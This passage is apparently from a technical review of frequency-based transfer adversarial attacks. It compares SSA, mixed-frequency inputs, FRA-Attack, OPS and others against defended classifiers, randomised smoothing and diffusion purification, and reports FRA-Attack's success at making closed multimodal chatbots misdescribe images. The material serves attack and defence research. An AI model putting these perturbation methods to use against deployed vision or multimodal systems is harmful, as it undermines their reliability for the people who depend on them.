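The attacks also differ in how many gradients they compute. TIM with DIM computes one per step, and adding SSA raises this to 20, so part of the 35.7-point gain could come from averaging alone. VT uses about as many gradients as SSA, but combined with TIM and DIM it averaged 54.5% from Inception-v3, compared with 74.7% for SSA, so extra computation cannot explain that lead. A fairer baseline for the spectrum step would be TIM with DIM averaged over 20 random resizings per step. The comparison between Admix and the strongest version of SSA is also uneven, because Admix computes 15 gradients per step and SSA computes as many as 100.

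Long and colleagues count any wrong label as a success but do not report the nine defences' accuracy on unaltered images, so some of the successes may be errors that the defended models would have made without the attack.

The published rates at least limit the size of the problem. Attacks rarely correct a mistake, so the clean error rate of a defence is probably no higher than the success rate of the weakest attack on it. Let s be the reported success rate and e the clean error rate. If every picture that the model already misclassifies stays misclassified, the success rate on the remaining pictures is

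(s − e) / (1 − e)

Against IncRes-v2ens, the weakest attack succeeded 27.7% of the time, so the 69.8% success rate for SSA with TIM and DIM corresponds to between 58% and 70% of the pictures that the network originally classified correctly. Against randomised smoothing, the weakest attack succeeded 55.0% of the time, so SSA's 71.8% corresponds to between 37% and 72% of the pictures originally classified correctly.

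The true figure for randomised smoothing may well be towards the lower end. Replacing the combination of TIM and DIM with the stronger SI-NI combination raised success against Inc-v3ens3 by 11.8 points but lowered it against randomised smoothing by 0.6, as one would expect if most of the 55% were errors the defence also makes on unaltered pictures. Classifying the 1,000 unaltered pictures with each defence would settle this and take far less computation than the attacks did.

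The surrogates and victims also have closely related designs. Inc-v3ens3 has the same design as the Inception-v3 surrogate, and IncRes-v2ens the same as Inception-ResNet-v2. When SSA with TIM and DIM used Inception-ResNet-v2 instead of Inception-v3 as its surrogate, its success rate rose by 9.4 points on IncRes-v2ens but by only 1.1 on Inc-v3ens3. A shared design probably helps the attack, so a test of how far SSA transfers should include defended networks from unrelated families.

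All of these results use a budget of 16, which is large even for transfer attacks. The default for a version of VT is 8 in the attack library adversarial-attacks-pytorch and 4 in thu-ml's *Source code for ares.attack.vmi_fgsm*. To first order, halving the budget halves a perturbation's effect on the victim's loss, but the success rate may fall by much more or much less than half, depending on how close the images are to the decision boundary. Random resizing might also matter more when a perturbation only just succeeds, which could be tested by measuring success against R&P and IncRes-v2ens at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Because Long and colleagues set the standard deviation of SSA's noise equal to the budget, such a test would also have to establish whether the noise should shrink with the budget.

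## Later frequency-based attacks on classifiers and multimodal models

The spectrum simulation attack (SSA) randomly rescales every frequency in an image. Its successors add fine detail from other images or filter fine detail out, and some target image-describing chatbots instead of classifiers.

### Mixed-frequency inputs

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples Through Mixed-Frequency Inputs*, started from Admix, which adds a faint second picture x′ to each copy. Because the Fourier transform is linear, an Admix copy splits into four parts:

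x + η · x′ = low(x) + high(x) + η · low(x′) + η · high(x′)

They suspected that high(x), the picture's own fine detail, causes overfitting, since ordinary networks learn to associate such detail with the label. Their attack, mixed-frequency inputs (MFI), removes some or all of it and puts in the other picture's fine detail. Gaussian noise ξ takes the place of η · low(x′). There are two versions:

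hard: low(x) + high(x′) + ξ

soft: low(x) + (1 − λ) · high(x) + λ · high(x′) + ξ

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The low part contains all frequencies within a radius of 100 around the centre of the Fourier spectrum. In a 299 × 299 picture, these waves have a period longer than about 3 pixels, so a copy still shows the original subject under a foreign texture. Each step averages 15 gradients, one for each combination of three other pictures and five brightness levels, as in Admix.

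Qian and colleagues justify the noise by arguing that most of its energy lies at low frequencies. That is wrong for noise drawn independently for each pixel, which has equal energy at all frequencies. The noise still helps, mostly against adversarially trained models.

The hard version has a consequence that they do not mention. The copy depends on x only through low(x), so by the chain rule

∇J = low(g)

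where g is the gradient at the copy. The attack therefore discards the finest part of every gradient, much as the translation-invariant method (TIM) does with its blur, but with a much finer cutoff. The soft version keeps that part at half strength on average. An attack that mixes in high frequencies thus also works as a low-pass filter.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, the hard version of MFI fooled ResNet-50 80.7% of the time and the soft version 82.4%, compared with 40.3% for the momentum attack. Qian and colleagues report that both versions beat eight earlier attacks, including SSA. However, their name for SSA is the one Long and colleagues use for the much weaker version without momentum. If Qian and colleagues did leave momentum out, the comparison favours MFI.

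MFI was also tested against seven defences: random resizing and padding (R&P) on IncRes-v2ens, and six others on Inc-v3ens3, mostly filters, compression and denoisers. With a single surrogate, the hard and soft versions of MFI, combined with random resizing (DIM) and TIM, had average success rates of 73.5% and 74.5%. Momentum combined with darkened copies (SIM), DIM and TIM averaged 59.7%. With four surrogates, the hard and soft versions reached 92.2% and 92.7%. The test did not include SSA.

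### Feature mixing and a test of random resizing without DIM

An attacker can also combine frequencies inside the surrogate. Weng, Luo and Li (2024), in *Exploring Frequencies via Feature Mixing and Meta-Learning for Improving Adversarial Transferability*, split the clean picture into a low-frequency part and a high-frequency part with a wavelet transform, which separates broad patterns from fine ones much as the DCT does. They run both parts through the surrogate and store the features, the intermediate values that the network computes at each layer. During the attack, they pick a layer at random and replace the features f of the adversarial image x̃ with a mixture:

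a · f(low(x)) + b · f(high(x)) + c · f(x̃)

The weights are random and add up to 1. The clean features move the network's prediction back towards the right label, so the perturbation has to overcome their effect.

This works with the whole adversarial image or with its low-frequency part alone. The full attack uses both in each step:

1. Take ten trial steps from the current image, computing each gradient with only the low-frequency part of the adversarial image.
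2. At each of the ten images this produces, compute the gradient with the whole image, and average the results.
3. Return to the starting image and move it along the sign of the low-frequency gradient plus that average.

Each full step of feature mixing needs 20 gradients, the same number as SSA. On the same graphics card, feature mixing took 714 seconds per 1,000 images and SSA took 741.

The next table gives success rates in per cent against defended models. The attacks use Inception-v3, Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2 as joint surrogates, with a budget of 16. VT is variance tuning, and GRA is the gradient relevance attack, which samples points around the current image. RS is randomised smoothing, and NRP is the trained purifier.

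| Attack | IncRes-v2ens alone | R&P | JPEG | RS | NRP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VT | 54.3 | 54.7 | 81.4 | 42.4 | 39.2 |
| Admix | 64.6 | 66.8 | 91.9 | 48.3 | 48.7 |
| SSA | 72.8 | 74.4 | 91.7 | 55.8 | 58.5 |
| GRA | 78.0 | 77.7 | 90.7 | 66.7 | 69.7 |
| Feature mixing | 90.9 | 88.8 | 96.0 | 66.2 | 66.3 |

The SSA row shows results for SSA with momentum but without DIM, which are missing from Long and colleagues' results. Even without DIM, SSA succeeded slightly more often against R&P than against IncRes-v2ens alone. Randomisation did not lower the success rate of any attack in the table by more than 2.1 points. SSA therefore does not need DIM to get past random resizing, and neither do attacks that do not use frequencies.

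Feature mixing clearly led against R&P and JPEG. Weng and colleagues write that it led against every advanced defence except NRP, but GRA also beat it by half a point against randomised smoothing.

### Sampling a neighbourhood in frequency

At each step, GRA draws 20 neighbours of the current image by shifting every pixel by a random amount of up to 56 levels. It then combines their gradients with the image's own, based on how similar they are. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Frequency-Guided Sample Relevance Attack* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) adapts this idea in an attack called FGSRA, which finds neighbours by changing the image's frequencies. FGSRA weights these neighbours by relevance, whereas SSA gives all its copies equal weight.

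FGSRA's weighting of samples may matter more than its use of frequencies. In Weng and colleagues' experiments with Inception-v3 as the only surrogate, SSA averaged 85.6% against three other undefended networks and GRA 83.2%. Against three adversarially trained networks, GRA was ahead, at 53.5% compared with 49.3%. Both attacks used momentum and about 20 gradients per step. Sampling in pixels can thus match sampling in frequency, at least when the attacker weights the samples. Running FGSRA once with neighbours drawn in pixels and once with equal weights would show whether its gains come from the frequency sampling or the weighting.

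### The joint frequency and spatial attack

The white-box attack by Jin and colleagues, which compares pixel and DCT gradients, divides each step in two. Let m be a mask with a 1 wherever the two gradients have the same sign and a 0 elsewhere, and let Δ(x) be the ordinary signed step at image x. The attack first moves the pixels where the gradients agree, then computes a new gradient and moves the rest:

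x̃ = x + m ⊙ Δ(x)

x* = x̃ + (1 − m) ⊙ Δ(x̃)

For a plain iterative attack, the two gradients are the same, so the mask contains only ones and the method reduces to the original attack. When the attack includes DIM, each gradient has its own random resizing, so the mask marks the pixels on which two random draws agree. The method also computes three gradients per step where the original computes one, so DIM with three random draws per step would be a fairer baseline than DIM with one.

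Jin and colleagues tested nine undefended networks at a perturbation budget of 1, computing each perturbation on the network under attack. The largest gain came with TIM on ResNet-50, where the success rate rose from 58.8% to 87.8%. Because none of the networks were defended, these results don't show how the attack performs against randomised or filtering defences. SSA reached 24.0% against Inception-v3 at the same budget, but Jin and colleagues excluded it from the comparison as unfair because it is designed for transfer.

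### Whether low or high frequencies transfer better

Feature mixing provides the most direct evidence for low frequencies, because Weng and colleagues ran the same attack with and without the adversarial image's fine detail. The table shows their average success rates when Inception-v3 is the surrogate and the targets are three other undefended networks and four adversarially trained ones.

| Part of the adversarial image used | Undefended networks | Adversarially trained networks |
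| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole image | 90.9 | 61.0 |
| Low frequencies only | 85.9 | 78.7 |
| Low frequencies, then whole image | 89.0 | 79.6 |

Leaving out the high frequencies lowered the attack's success rate by 5 percentage points against ordinary networks but raised it by almost 18 points against adversarially trained ones. The largest gain was on IncRes-v2ens, where the success rate rose from 42.6% to 68.6%. Weng and colleagues also switched between the whole image and the version without high frequencies partway through an attack. Using the whole image for more steps raised success against ordinary networks and lowered it against adversarially trained ones.

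Other attacks use only low frequencies from the start. In *LFAA*, Wang, Shi and Wang train a network to generate low-frequency perturbations that make a model predict a chosen label. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) also build on a preference for low frequencies in *Exploiting Pre-Trained Models and Low-Frequency Preference for Cost-Effective Transfer-based Attack*.

By contrast, *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* found that SSA works better when it changes only high frequencies, and much of MFI's success comes from the fine detail it borrows. *FACL-Attack* (2024) randomises the low and high frequencies and leaves the middle ones unchanged, on the theory that these carry features shared by different kinds of pictures.

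This disagreement arises partly because the experiments vary different things. Weng and colleagues restrict the frequencies that the perturbation can use. MFI and the high-frequency variant of SSA change the fine detail of the temporary copies, which makes it harder for the attack to depend on how the surrogate responds to that detail. The hard version of MFI does both, replacing the fine detail in the copies and removing it from the gradient. The cutoffs are also similar, since MFI replaces waves shorter than about 3 pixels and the low-frequency part in feature mixing consists mostly of waves longer than about 4 pixels.

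SSA does not produce especially smooth perturbations. Weng and colleagues measured how much each attack changed the low-frequency part of the image. SSA and GRA both scored 320, and Admix scored 311. Feature mixing scored 570, although its total distortion was only 2% larger than SSA's.

The type of victim model explains much of the remaining difference. In Qian and colleagues' ablation, borrowed fine detail helped most against ordinary networks, while noise helped most against adversarially trained ones. They attribute this to training, which leaves ordinary networks reliant on local detail and adversarially trained ones on the overall layout. Jiang and Chen's measurements agree, since adversarial training lowered the high-frequency share of ResNet-50's gradient, and perturbations have little effect at frequencies to which a model hardly responds.

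Most of the evidence about adversarially trained victim models comes from a few 2017 Inception networks. Some attacks also do not fit a simple division into low-frequency and high-frequency methods. *Improving adversarial transferability through frequency enhanced momentum* (2024) reports gains on both ordinary and adversarially trained models. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Attacks via Frequency-Consistent Regularization* (2026) makes perturbations less dependent on any particular mix of frequencies, and its gains are often larger on adversarially trained models. *Boosting the transferability of adversarial attacks* confines the perturbation to frequencies that matter to many models, and reports better transfer with a smaller total change.

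A cleaner test would attack pairs of networks with the same design, one trained ordinarily and the other adversarially, using perturbations restricted to one frequency band at a time. If the most effective band depended on the training and not on the design, model type would be the explanation.

### Google's Bard in 2023

A multimodal language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. It has no fixed list of labels, so the attacker must define success differently, for example as a wrong description of the image.

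*How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (2023), by Dong, Chen and colleagues, describes an early use of SSA against a multimodal model, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. The attack combined SSA with the common weakness attack (CWA), an ensemble method that looks for a perturbation in a flat region of the loss shared by several surrogate models. It generated the images without querying Bard, and they made Bard give a wrong description 22% of the time.

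Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested the combination against six newer closed models on 100 pictures, and it never succeeded. Their test was harder because an attack succeeded only if the model described a particular other picture, whereas the 22% on Bard counted any wrong description. The two results therefore do not show that newer models resist SSA better.

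### FRA-Attack

Yuan and colleagues' attack, FRA-Attack, uses frequencies in both the loss and the gradient. The attacker tries to make a model describe a source picture, such as a dog, as if it were a target picture, such as a clock tower. The surrogates are three versions of CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. Each version cuts a picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It also produces one summary embedding for the whole picture.

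The main part of the loss pulls the summary embedding of the altered source towards that of the target. The second part compares the patches. With P patches and embeddings e₀, e₁ and so on, the attack applies a DCT along the sequence of patches:

Fₖ = Σ eₙ · cos( (π/P) · (n + ½) · k ), for n = 0 to P − 1

F₀ is the sum of all the patch embeddings, so it mostly repeats the summary. The attack ignores every Fₖ with k below 10, selects the ten strongest of the rest, and matches them to those of the target picture. Yuan and colleagues argue that this "high-pass" objective concentrates the attack on the picture's main subject, which different models all attend to.

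"High frequency" has an unusual meaning here because the DCT runs over a sequence of patches, not over pixels. One of the surrogates divides the picture into 14 rows of 14 patches, ordered row by row. A difference between the top and bottom halves of the picture changes once along the sequence and appears at k = 1. A difference between the left and right halves repeats every 14 patches, so it appears mainly at k = 28. Broad left-right layout therefore counts as high frequency in the objective. The average success rate stayed between 60.0% and 60.7% as the cutoff moved from 5 to 20.

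The second component is a low-pass filter on the pixel gradient G:

G̃ = IDCT( (1 − d)^1.5 ⊙ DCT(G) )

Here d is a coefficient's distance from the upper left corner of the spectrum, scaled to 1 at the highest frequency. The filter weakens high frequencies gradually and does not use the surrogate, so it cannot overfit to it. According to the two formulas, it preserves a much larger share of a striped pattern than TIM's narrower blur does.

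| Period of the stripes in pixels | FRA-Attack's filter | TIM, σ = 2.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 16% | 0% |
| 4 | 52% | 0% |
| 8 | 75% | 19% |
| 16 | 87% | 66% |
| 32 | 93% | 90% |

The two components are compatible, even though the loss favours high frequencies and the filter favours low ones. The loss selects variation between patches 14 to 32 pixels wide, and the filter retains most pixel patterns at that scale.

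### Success against closed models

Yuan and colleagues used 1,000 image pairs, a budget of 16 and 300 steps. They asked each victim model to describe the adversarial image and the target image, then had another model, GPT-4o, rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. They counted a score above 0.5 as success, which meant that the descriptions had at least the same subject, with some details missing or different.

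The table gives success rates in per cent against six closed models, with the strongest earlier attack, M-Attack-V2, for comparison. The last two columns show how FRA-Attack's results change with the threshold.

| Victim | M-Attack-V2, above 0.5 | FRA-Attack, above 0.5 | FRA-Attack, above 0.3 | FRA-Attack, above 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.2 | 46.9 | 72.3 | 33.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.9 | 44.5 | 75.4 | 26.8 |
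| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.5 | 76.8 | 94.2 | 58.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.9 | 72.9 | 92.1 | 57.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.5 | 50.8 | 84.4 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 67.4 | 92.9 | 45.5 |

Four weaker attacks succeeded on at most 1% of pictures against these closed models, so chance agreement between descriptions can explain very little of the result. It could explain more of the result for the open model Gemma 3, on which the same weak attacks succeeded for 9% to 16% of pictures and FRA-Attack for 28.0%. Versions of the closed models that reason at length before answering were about as vulnerable, with success rates of 46.1% for GPT-5.4, 74.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 51.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. Reasoning cannot easily correct a description if the model has already misperceived the picture.

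Both frequency components helped on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Removing the gradient filter lowered success to 39.0% on GPT-5.4 and 72.7% on Claude Opus 4.6, and removing the patch objective lowered it to 38.7% and 74.0%. On Gemini 3 Flash, removing the filter raised success slightly, to 53.1%. Both reduced versions still beat M-Attack-V2 on all three models. Yuan and colleagues do not report results with both components removed, so some of that lead may come from other differences between the attacks, such as the optimiser.

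The choice of exponent also benefited from feedback that a pure transfer attacker would not have. On 100 pairs and six victims, average success was 62.8% without the filter, 60.5% with an exponent of 0.5, 69.0% with 1.5 and 63.0% with 2. If filtering helps, the very mild filter at 0.5 should not do worse than no filter, so part of the peak at 1.5 is probably chance.

The number of surrogates mattered far more. With one CLIP network instead of three, the success rate on 100 pairs was 6% for GPT-5.4, 23% for Claude and 14% for Gemini. The budget mattered just as much, with the average success rate across the three models rising from 4.0% at a budget of 4 to 28.3% at 8, 60.0% at 16 and 80.0% at 32.

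### Compression, cropping and blur

Yuan and colleagues also processed the adversarial images before sending them to three of the closed models. The table shows FRA-Attack's percentage success rates on 100 pairs, so differences of several points may be due to chance. The first row comes from their comparison of optimisers, which used the same settings.

| Processing | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
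| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82 | 43 | 55 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 80 | 48 | 55 |
| Central 90% of the picture, enlarged to full size | 83 | 59 | 63 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 0.5 | 29 | 3 | 22 |

JPEG compression had no measurable effect, and cropping did not protect any of the models. The attack crops the image at random while computing the perturbation, so the perturbation is optimised to work after cropping, much as DIM optimises for random resizing.

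A Gaussian blur with σ = 0.5 cut average attack success from 60% to 18%, a larger drop than halving the attacker's budget caused. This is surprising because the blur is weak. It preserves 57% of the contrast of stripes with a period of 2 pixels and 79% for a period of 4, and a perturbation spread evenly over all frequencies would keep about 64% of its strength. M-Attack-V2 did similarly badly under the blur, with success rates of 21% on Claude, 5% on GPT-5.4 and 13% on Gemini.

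Yuan and colleagues argue that their gradient filter steers the perturbation towards low frequencies, which such defences do not remove. The JPEG result fits that argument, but the blur result does not. This may be because the attack takes the sign of the filtered gradient at each step, which restores some of the fine detail. Alternatively, the blur may have been stronger than its stated setting. Measuring the spectrum of the finished perturbations before and after the blur would help distinguish these explanations.

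All three kinds of processing were fixed, so these results do not show how well FRA-Attack would work against a randomised defence. The cropping result suggests that mild random resizing would offer little protection. Random blurring looks more promising, but only against an attacker who does not expect it. An attacker who expects it could randomly blur the copies while computing the perturbation.

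## Spectrum attacks against randomised smoothing and diffusion purification

Random resizing leaves an image almost intact, whereas randomised smoothing and diffusion purification add enough noise to hide most of its fine detail. The spectrum simulation attack (SSA) is less effective against these two defences. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, SSA fooled seven undefended networks between 50.7% and 88.8% of the time, randomised smoothing 36.5% of the time, and diffusion purification 35.0% of the time. The plain iterative attack (I-FGSM) fooled the same two defences 26.2% and 8.7% of the time.

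### The vote and its certificate

Randomised smoothing needs a network f that can cope with noise, usually because its training included noisy pictures. To classify a picture x, the defence takes three steps:

1. Make n copies of x and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Run f on each copy.
3. Return the label with the most votes.

This defence comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let p be the probability that f gives the winning label to a random noisy copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that if p is above one half, no perturbation shorter than

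R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. The length here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution that has a share p of the distribution below it. It equals 0 for p = 0.5 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius R is therefore 0.58.

Geometrically, the noisy copies form a round cloud centred on the picture, and a perturbation shifts the whole cloud. The shift does the most damage if the boundary of f is flat and at right angles to the direction of the shift. If a share p of the cloud starts on the correct side of such a boundary, the boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the centre, and the perturbation has to move the cloud that far before half of it is on the wrong side.

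In practice the defender doesn't know p and estimates a lower limit for it from the votes. If all n copies agree, p is at least 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9% confidence. For 100 copies, the number in Long and colleagues' experiments, this limit is 0.933, so at σ = 0.25 the certified radius cannot exceed 0.375. With 100,000 copies, the radius can reach 0.95 at the same σ.

### Why the certificate does not cover these attacks

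The benchmark's pictures have 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values. Changing each of them by the full budget of 16 gives a perturbation of length

(16/255) · √150,528 ≈ 24.3

A change of 16 levels at every pixel value has a length of 24.3, about 26 times the largest radius (0.95) that 100,000 unanimous votes can certify. Even a change of one level at every value has a length of 1.5, which exceeds that radius. The certificate covers changes of 16 levels in only about 230 of the 150,528 values. An iterative attack changes some pixels by less than the limit, so its perturbations are somewhat shorter than 24.3, but still much longer than 0.95.

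Adding more noise would not solve the problem. To certify robustness to a perturbation of length 24.3 with 100,000 unanimous votes, σ would have to be about 6.4, which is more than six times the full range from black to white, and no network could recognise a picture under that much noise.

Beyond the certified radius, the defence may still hold, but only experiments can show whether it does. At each pixel value, the noise has a standard deviation of 64 levels (σ = 0.25), and the attacker can change the value by at most 16. Along the direction of the perturbation, however, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, while the perturbation has a length of up to 24.3. A network that responded only to that direction would easily detect the perturbation. The certificate has to cover such a network, but real networks are less extreme.

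### How diffusion purification works

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from pure noise and cleaning it in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used such a model to clean adversarial images:

1. Weaken the picture and add noise: xₜ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z, where z is fresh Gaussian noise. The number a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises.
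2. Run the diffusion model from noise level t back to 0, removing a little noise at each step. In the usual version, each step also adds a small amount of fresh noise.
3. Give the cleaned picture to an ordinary classifier.

The randomness comes from z and from the fresh noise in the second step. A higher t hides more of the perturbation but also more of the image. The model then has to generate the missing detail, and with too much noise it may generate a different subject.

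The settings vary between studies. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink*, used t = 400 and placed an ordinary ResNet-101 behind the purifier. They also enlarged each picture from 224 to 256 pixels before purification and shrank it afterwards, which by itself disturbs fine patterns. On the common schedule of 1,000 steps, t = 400 corresponds to an *a* of about 0.2. The picture then keeps 44% of its contrast, and the noise is equivalent to about 260 levels on the original picture, four times the noise in Long and colleagues' version of randomised smoothing.

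### How much of the robustness comes from randomness

A white-box attacker has to compute the gradient through every denoising step as well as through the classifier, which takes a lot of memory. Approximating the gradient to save memory can give a poor attack direction, so a purifier may look robust because the attack was weak. The random noise also makes the attack harder by changing the gradient on each run.

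When Lucas and colleagues reused a single noise pattern, the purifier's accuracy under attack fell only from 88% to 67%. The remaining accuracy cannot come from unpredictability, since the noise was constant. It could reflect real protection from the purifier or a failure to find good gradients through it, and the experiment does not show which.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* found a correlation of only 0.17 between the gradient from expectation over transformation (EOT) and the purifier's actual gradient. An attacker can still make progress with the EOT gradient, though each step is less efficient. Two unrelated directions typically have a correlation of only about 0.02, even for the small images of CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 pixel values.

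Transfer attacks avoid these difficulties because they never compute a gradient through the purifier. Their success still sets an upper limit on the purifier's robust accuracy.

### Which frequencies survive the noise

Gaussian noise has the same strength at every frequency, but a photograph does not. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) shows what this means for a perturbation. Suppose that a coefficient typically has size c in ordinary pictures, and that the noise has standard deviation σ. The best linear filter for removing the noise then multiplies the coefficient by

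c² / (c² + σ²)

The filter weakens a perturbation at that frequency by the same factor. The table gives the factor for noise of 64 levels.

| Typical size of the coefficient | Share that the filter keeps |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 2% |
| 64 | 50% |
| 300 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% |

Large coefficients mostly belong to low frequencies, so the filter removes fine detail and keeps broad shapes. Training on noisy pictures similarly rewards smoothed classifiers and diffusion models for ignoring frequencies where the noise is stronger than the picture, although they are not linear filters. A smooth perturbation should therefore have an advantage against both defences.

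The benchmark supports this. The patch-wise attack, whose perturbations are probably coarser, has a lower average success rate than variance tuning (VT), at 44.7% compared with 52.7%, but a higher one against both noise-based defences. It succeeded 35.0% of the time against smoothing and 38.3% against purification, compared with 30.5% and 22.9% for VT.

### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested more than a hundred transfer attacks, most of them on the 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images with a perturbation budget of 16, ten steps and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The thirteen target models were the surrogate itself, seven other undefended networks and five defended models.

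SSA runs on top of the momentum attack in this benchmark, so the momentum attack is a fairer baseline than I-FGSM. Compared with that baseline, the spectrum step and the averaging over copies together added 9.1 points against smoothing and 21.7 against purification.

The table gives success rates in per cent. DEM is a version of the diverse inputs method (DIM) that averages gradients over several random resizings at each step. BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image.

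| Attack | Average over 13 models | Randomised smoothing | Diffusion purification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I-FGSM | 27.7 | 26.2 | 8.7 |
| Momentum | 38.3 | 27.4 | 13.3 |
| Feature mixing | 60.7 | 35.8 | 36.8 |
| DEM | 68.1 | 36.0 | 35.6 |
| SSA | 68.7 | 36.5 | 35.0 |
| FGSRA | 68.8 | 36.3 | 32.2 |
| GRA | 67.9 | 43.1 | 41.3 |
| Mixed-frequency inputs | 67.8 | 44.7 | 46.5 |
| BSR | 74.0 | 33.2 | 32.4 |
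| Operator perturbation (OPS) | 91.2 | 69.4 | 88.9 |
| DRA | 86.4 | 85.7 | 75.3 |

DEM combines DIM's resizing with averaging in each step, which makes it close to the baseline missing from Long and colleagues' experiments. It performed almost identically to SSA against both noise-based defences and on average, so varying the sizes of the copies worked as well as varying their frequencies. SSA did clearly better against NRP, the trained purifier, fooling it 75.3% of the time compared with 59.3% for DEM.

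GRA samples neighbours of the image in pixel space, while FGSRA samples them in the frequency domain. FGSRA did slightly better on average, but GRA fooled smoothing 6.8 percentage points more often and purification 9.1 points more often. GRA's random pixel shifts are about twice as strong as SSA's noise, so its perturbations have to fool the model despite larger random changes to the image.

Mixed-frequency inputs beat SSA by 8.2 points against smoothing and 11.5 against purification, although SSA was slightly ahead on average. Replacing the image's fine detail may help a perturbation survive defences that discard such detail. But GRA, which has no frequency step, came within a few points of the mixed-frequency results, so the advantage could also come from the noise that both attacks add.

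DRA changes the surrogate instead of the input. It fine-tunes the network so that its gradients more closely follow the distribution of real images in each class. Even with the ordinary momentum update, perturbations from this surrogate fooled randomised smoothing 85.7% of the time, more than those from any transformation. The defence's robust accuracy at this budget is therefore at most 14.3%.

### Errors without an attack

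These success rates include pictures that a defence misclassifies even without an attack, although Wang and colleagues define an adversarial example as starting from a correctly classified picture.

Randomised smoothing probably misclassifies close to 26% of clean images. I-FGSM, the single-step attack and the momentum attack had success rates between 26.2% and 27.4% against it, although their rates against other networks differed widely. This suggests that none of them caused many errors beyond those it already makes on clean images. The lowest success rate against diffusion purification in the benchmark is 8.4%, so its error on clean images is unlikely to be much higher.

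Removing these errors changes how the results compare. If the clean error is 26.2% for smoothing and 8.4% for purification, the attacks fooled the following percentages of the pictures that each defence originally classified correctly:

| Attack | Randomised smoothing | Diffusion purification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SSA | 14 | 29 |
| Mixed-frequency inputs | 25 | 42 |
| OPS | 59 | 88 |
| DRA | 81 | 73 |

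By this estimate, SSA was about twice as successful against diffusion purification as against randomised smoothing, although its published success rates against the two defences were similar, at 36.5% and 35.0%.

One reason may be that the defences use different classifiers. A smoothed classifier is trained on noisy images, so a perturbation has to fool a network that already relies less on fine detail. Purification normally passes the cleaned image to an ordinary network, which has no further defence against any perturbation that remains.

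### How operator perturbation works

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, introduced OPS, short for operator-perturbation-based stochastic optimization. It combines random noise with random chains of picture transformations. The basic transformations, or operators, are common data augmentations, the brightness scaling of the scale-invariant method, and DIM's resizing and padding. Each step works as follows:

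1. Compute the gradient at the current adversarial image.
2. Draw Nₑ noise patterns δ. Their maximum strength varies, so some barely change the picture and others change it a lot.
3. For each noise pattern, draw Nₚ operators. An operator may be one basic transformation or a chain of several.
4. Compute the gradient through every combination of noise and operator.
5. Average all the gradients and use the result in the momentum attack's update.

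The attack thus tries to

maximise E[ J(f(op(x′ + δ)), y) ] over all x′ within the budget

and needs Nₑ · Nₚ + 1 gradients per step. With five operators for each of four noise patterns, that makes 21, about as many as SSA. The largest setting that Guo and colleagues tested has 30 of each and needs 901.

They justify the method by treating each classifier as a point in a space of functions. The distance between two classifiers is the difference between their average losses on ordinary pictures:

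d(h₁, h₂) = | F(h₁) − F(h₂) |

The surrogate and the victim both classify ordinary pictures well, so their losses are small and the two points are close together. OPS imitates the victim by sampling other points near the surrogate.

This distance is too crude to explain transfer. Two networks with equal average loss have distance zero even if they rely on different features, and a perturbation crafted against one may not affect the other. Long and colleagues' proof for SSA has a similar gap. The evidence for OPS is its measured attack success.

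That success does not depend on pictures that were already misclassified before the attack. Wang and colleagues also ran targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label and so rarely succeed by accident. OPS reached the target label on 36.3% of pictures against smoothing and 39.1% against purification. The eight other attacks compared, which did not include SSA, never exceeded 0.1% against smoothing or 2.9% against purification. OPS was less successful against the seven undefended networks, at 13.0% to 34.3%, than against either noise-based defence. Its perturbations seem to rely on patterns that remain recognisable under noise.

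OPS defeats purification at this budget without randomly rescaling DCT coefficients, so an explicit spectrum step is not necessary. Some OPS operators, such as resizing and darkening, do affect frequencies, but none of the three types that Guo and colleagues list works on the spectrum directly. A spectrum step might still help as an additional operator, which an attacker could test by adding it to OPS while keeping the number of gradients constant.

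### The same attacks with 21 copies

Wang and colleagues criticise how researchers compare transfer attacks. In their benchmark, several gradient-based attacks published after VT were weaker than VT, with averages as low as 31.4%. They attribute this to missing baselines in the original studies. They also object to comparing transformation attacks only with gradient-based attacks, which are often weaker. Their benchmark fixes the surrogate, budget and number of steps, but each attack has its own settings, so the number of gradients per step still varies.

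Liu and colleagues controlled for that number. Their original attack, block stretch and shrink, cuts the picture at random points across its width, then widens some pieces and narrows others so that the picture keeps its overall size. It then does the same from top to bottom. With the default two cuts, each piece ends up between 14% and 60% of the picture's width. The aim is to vary local detail without disturbing the overall layout.

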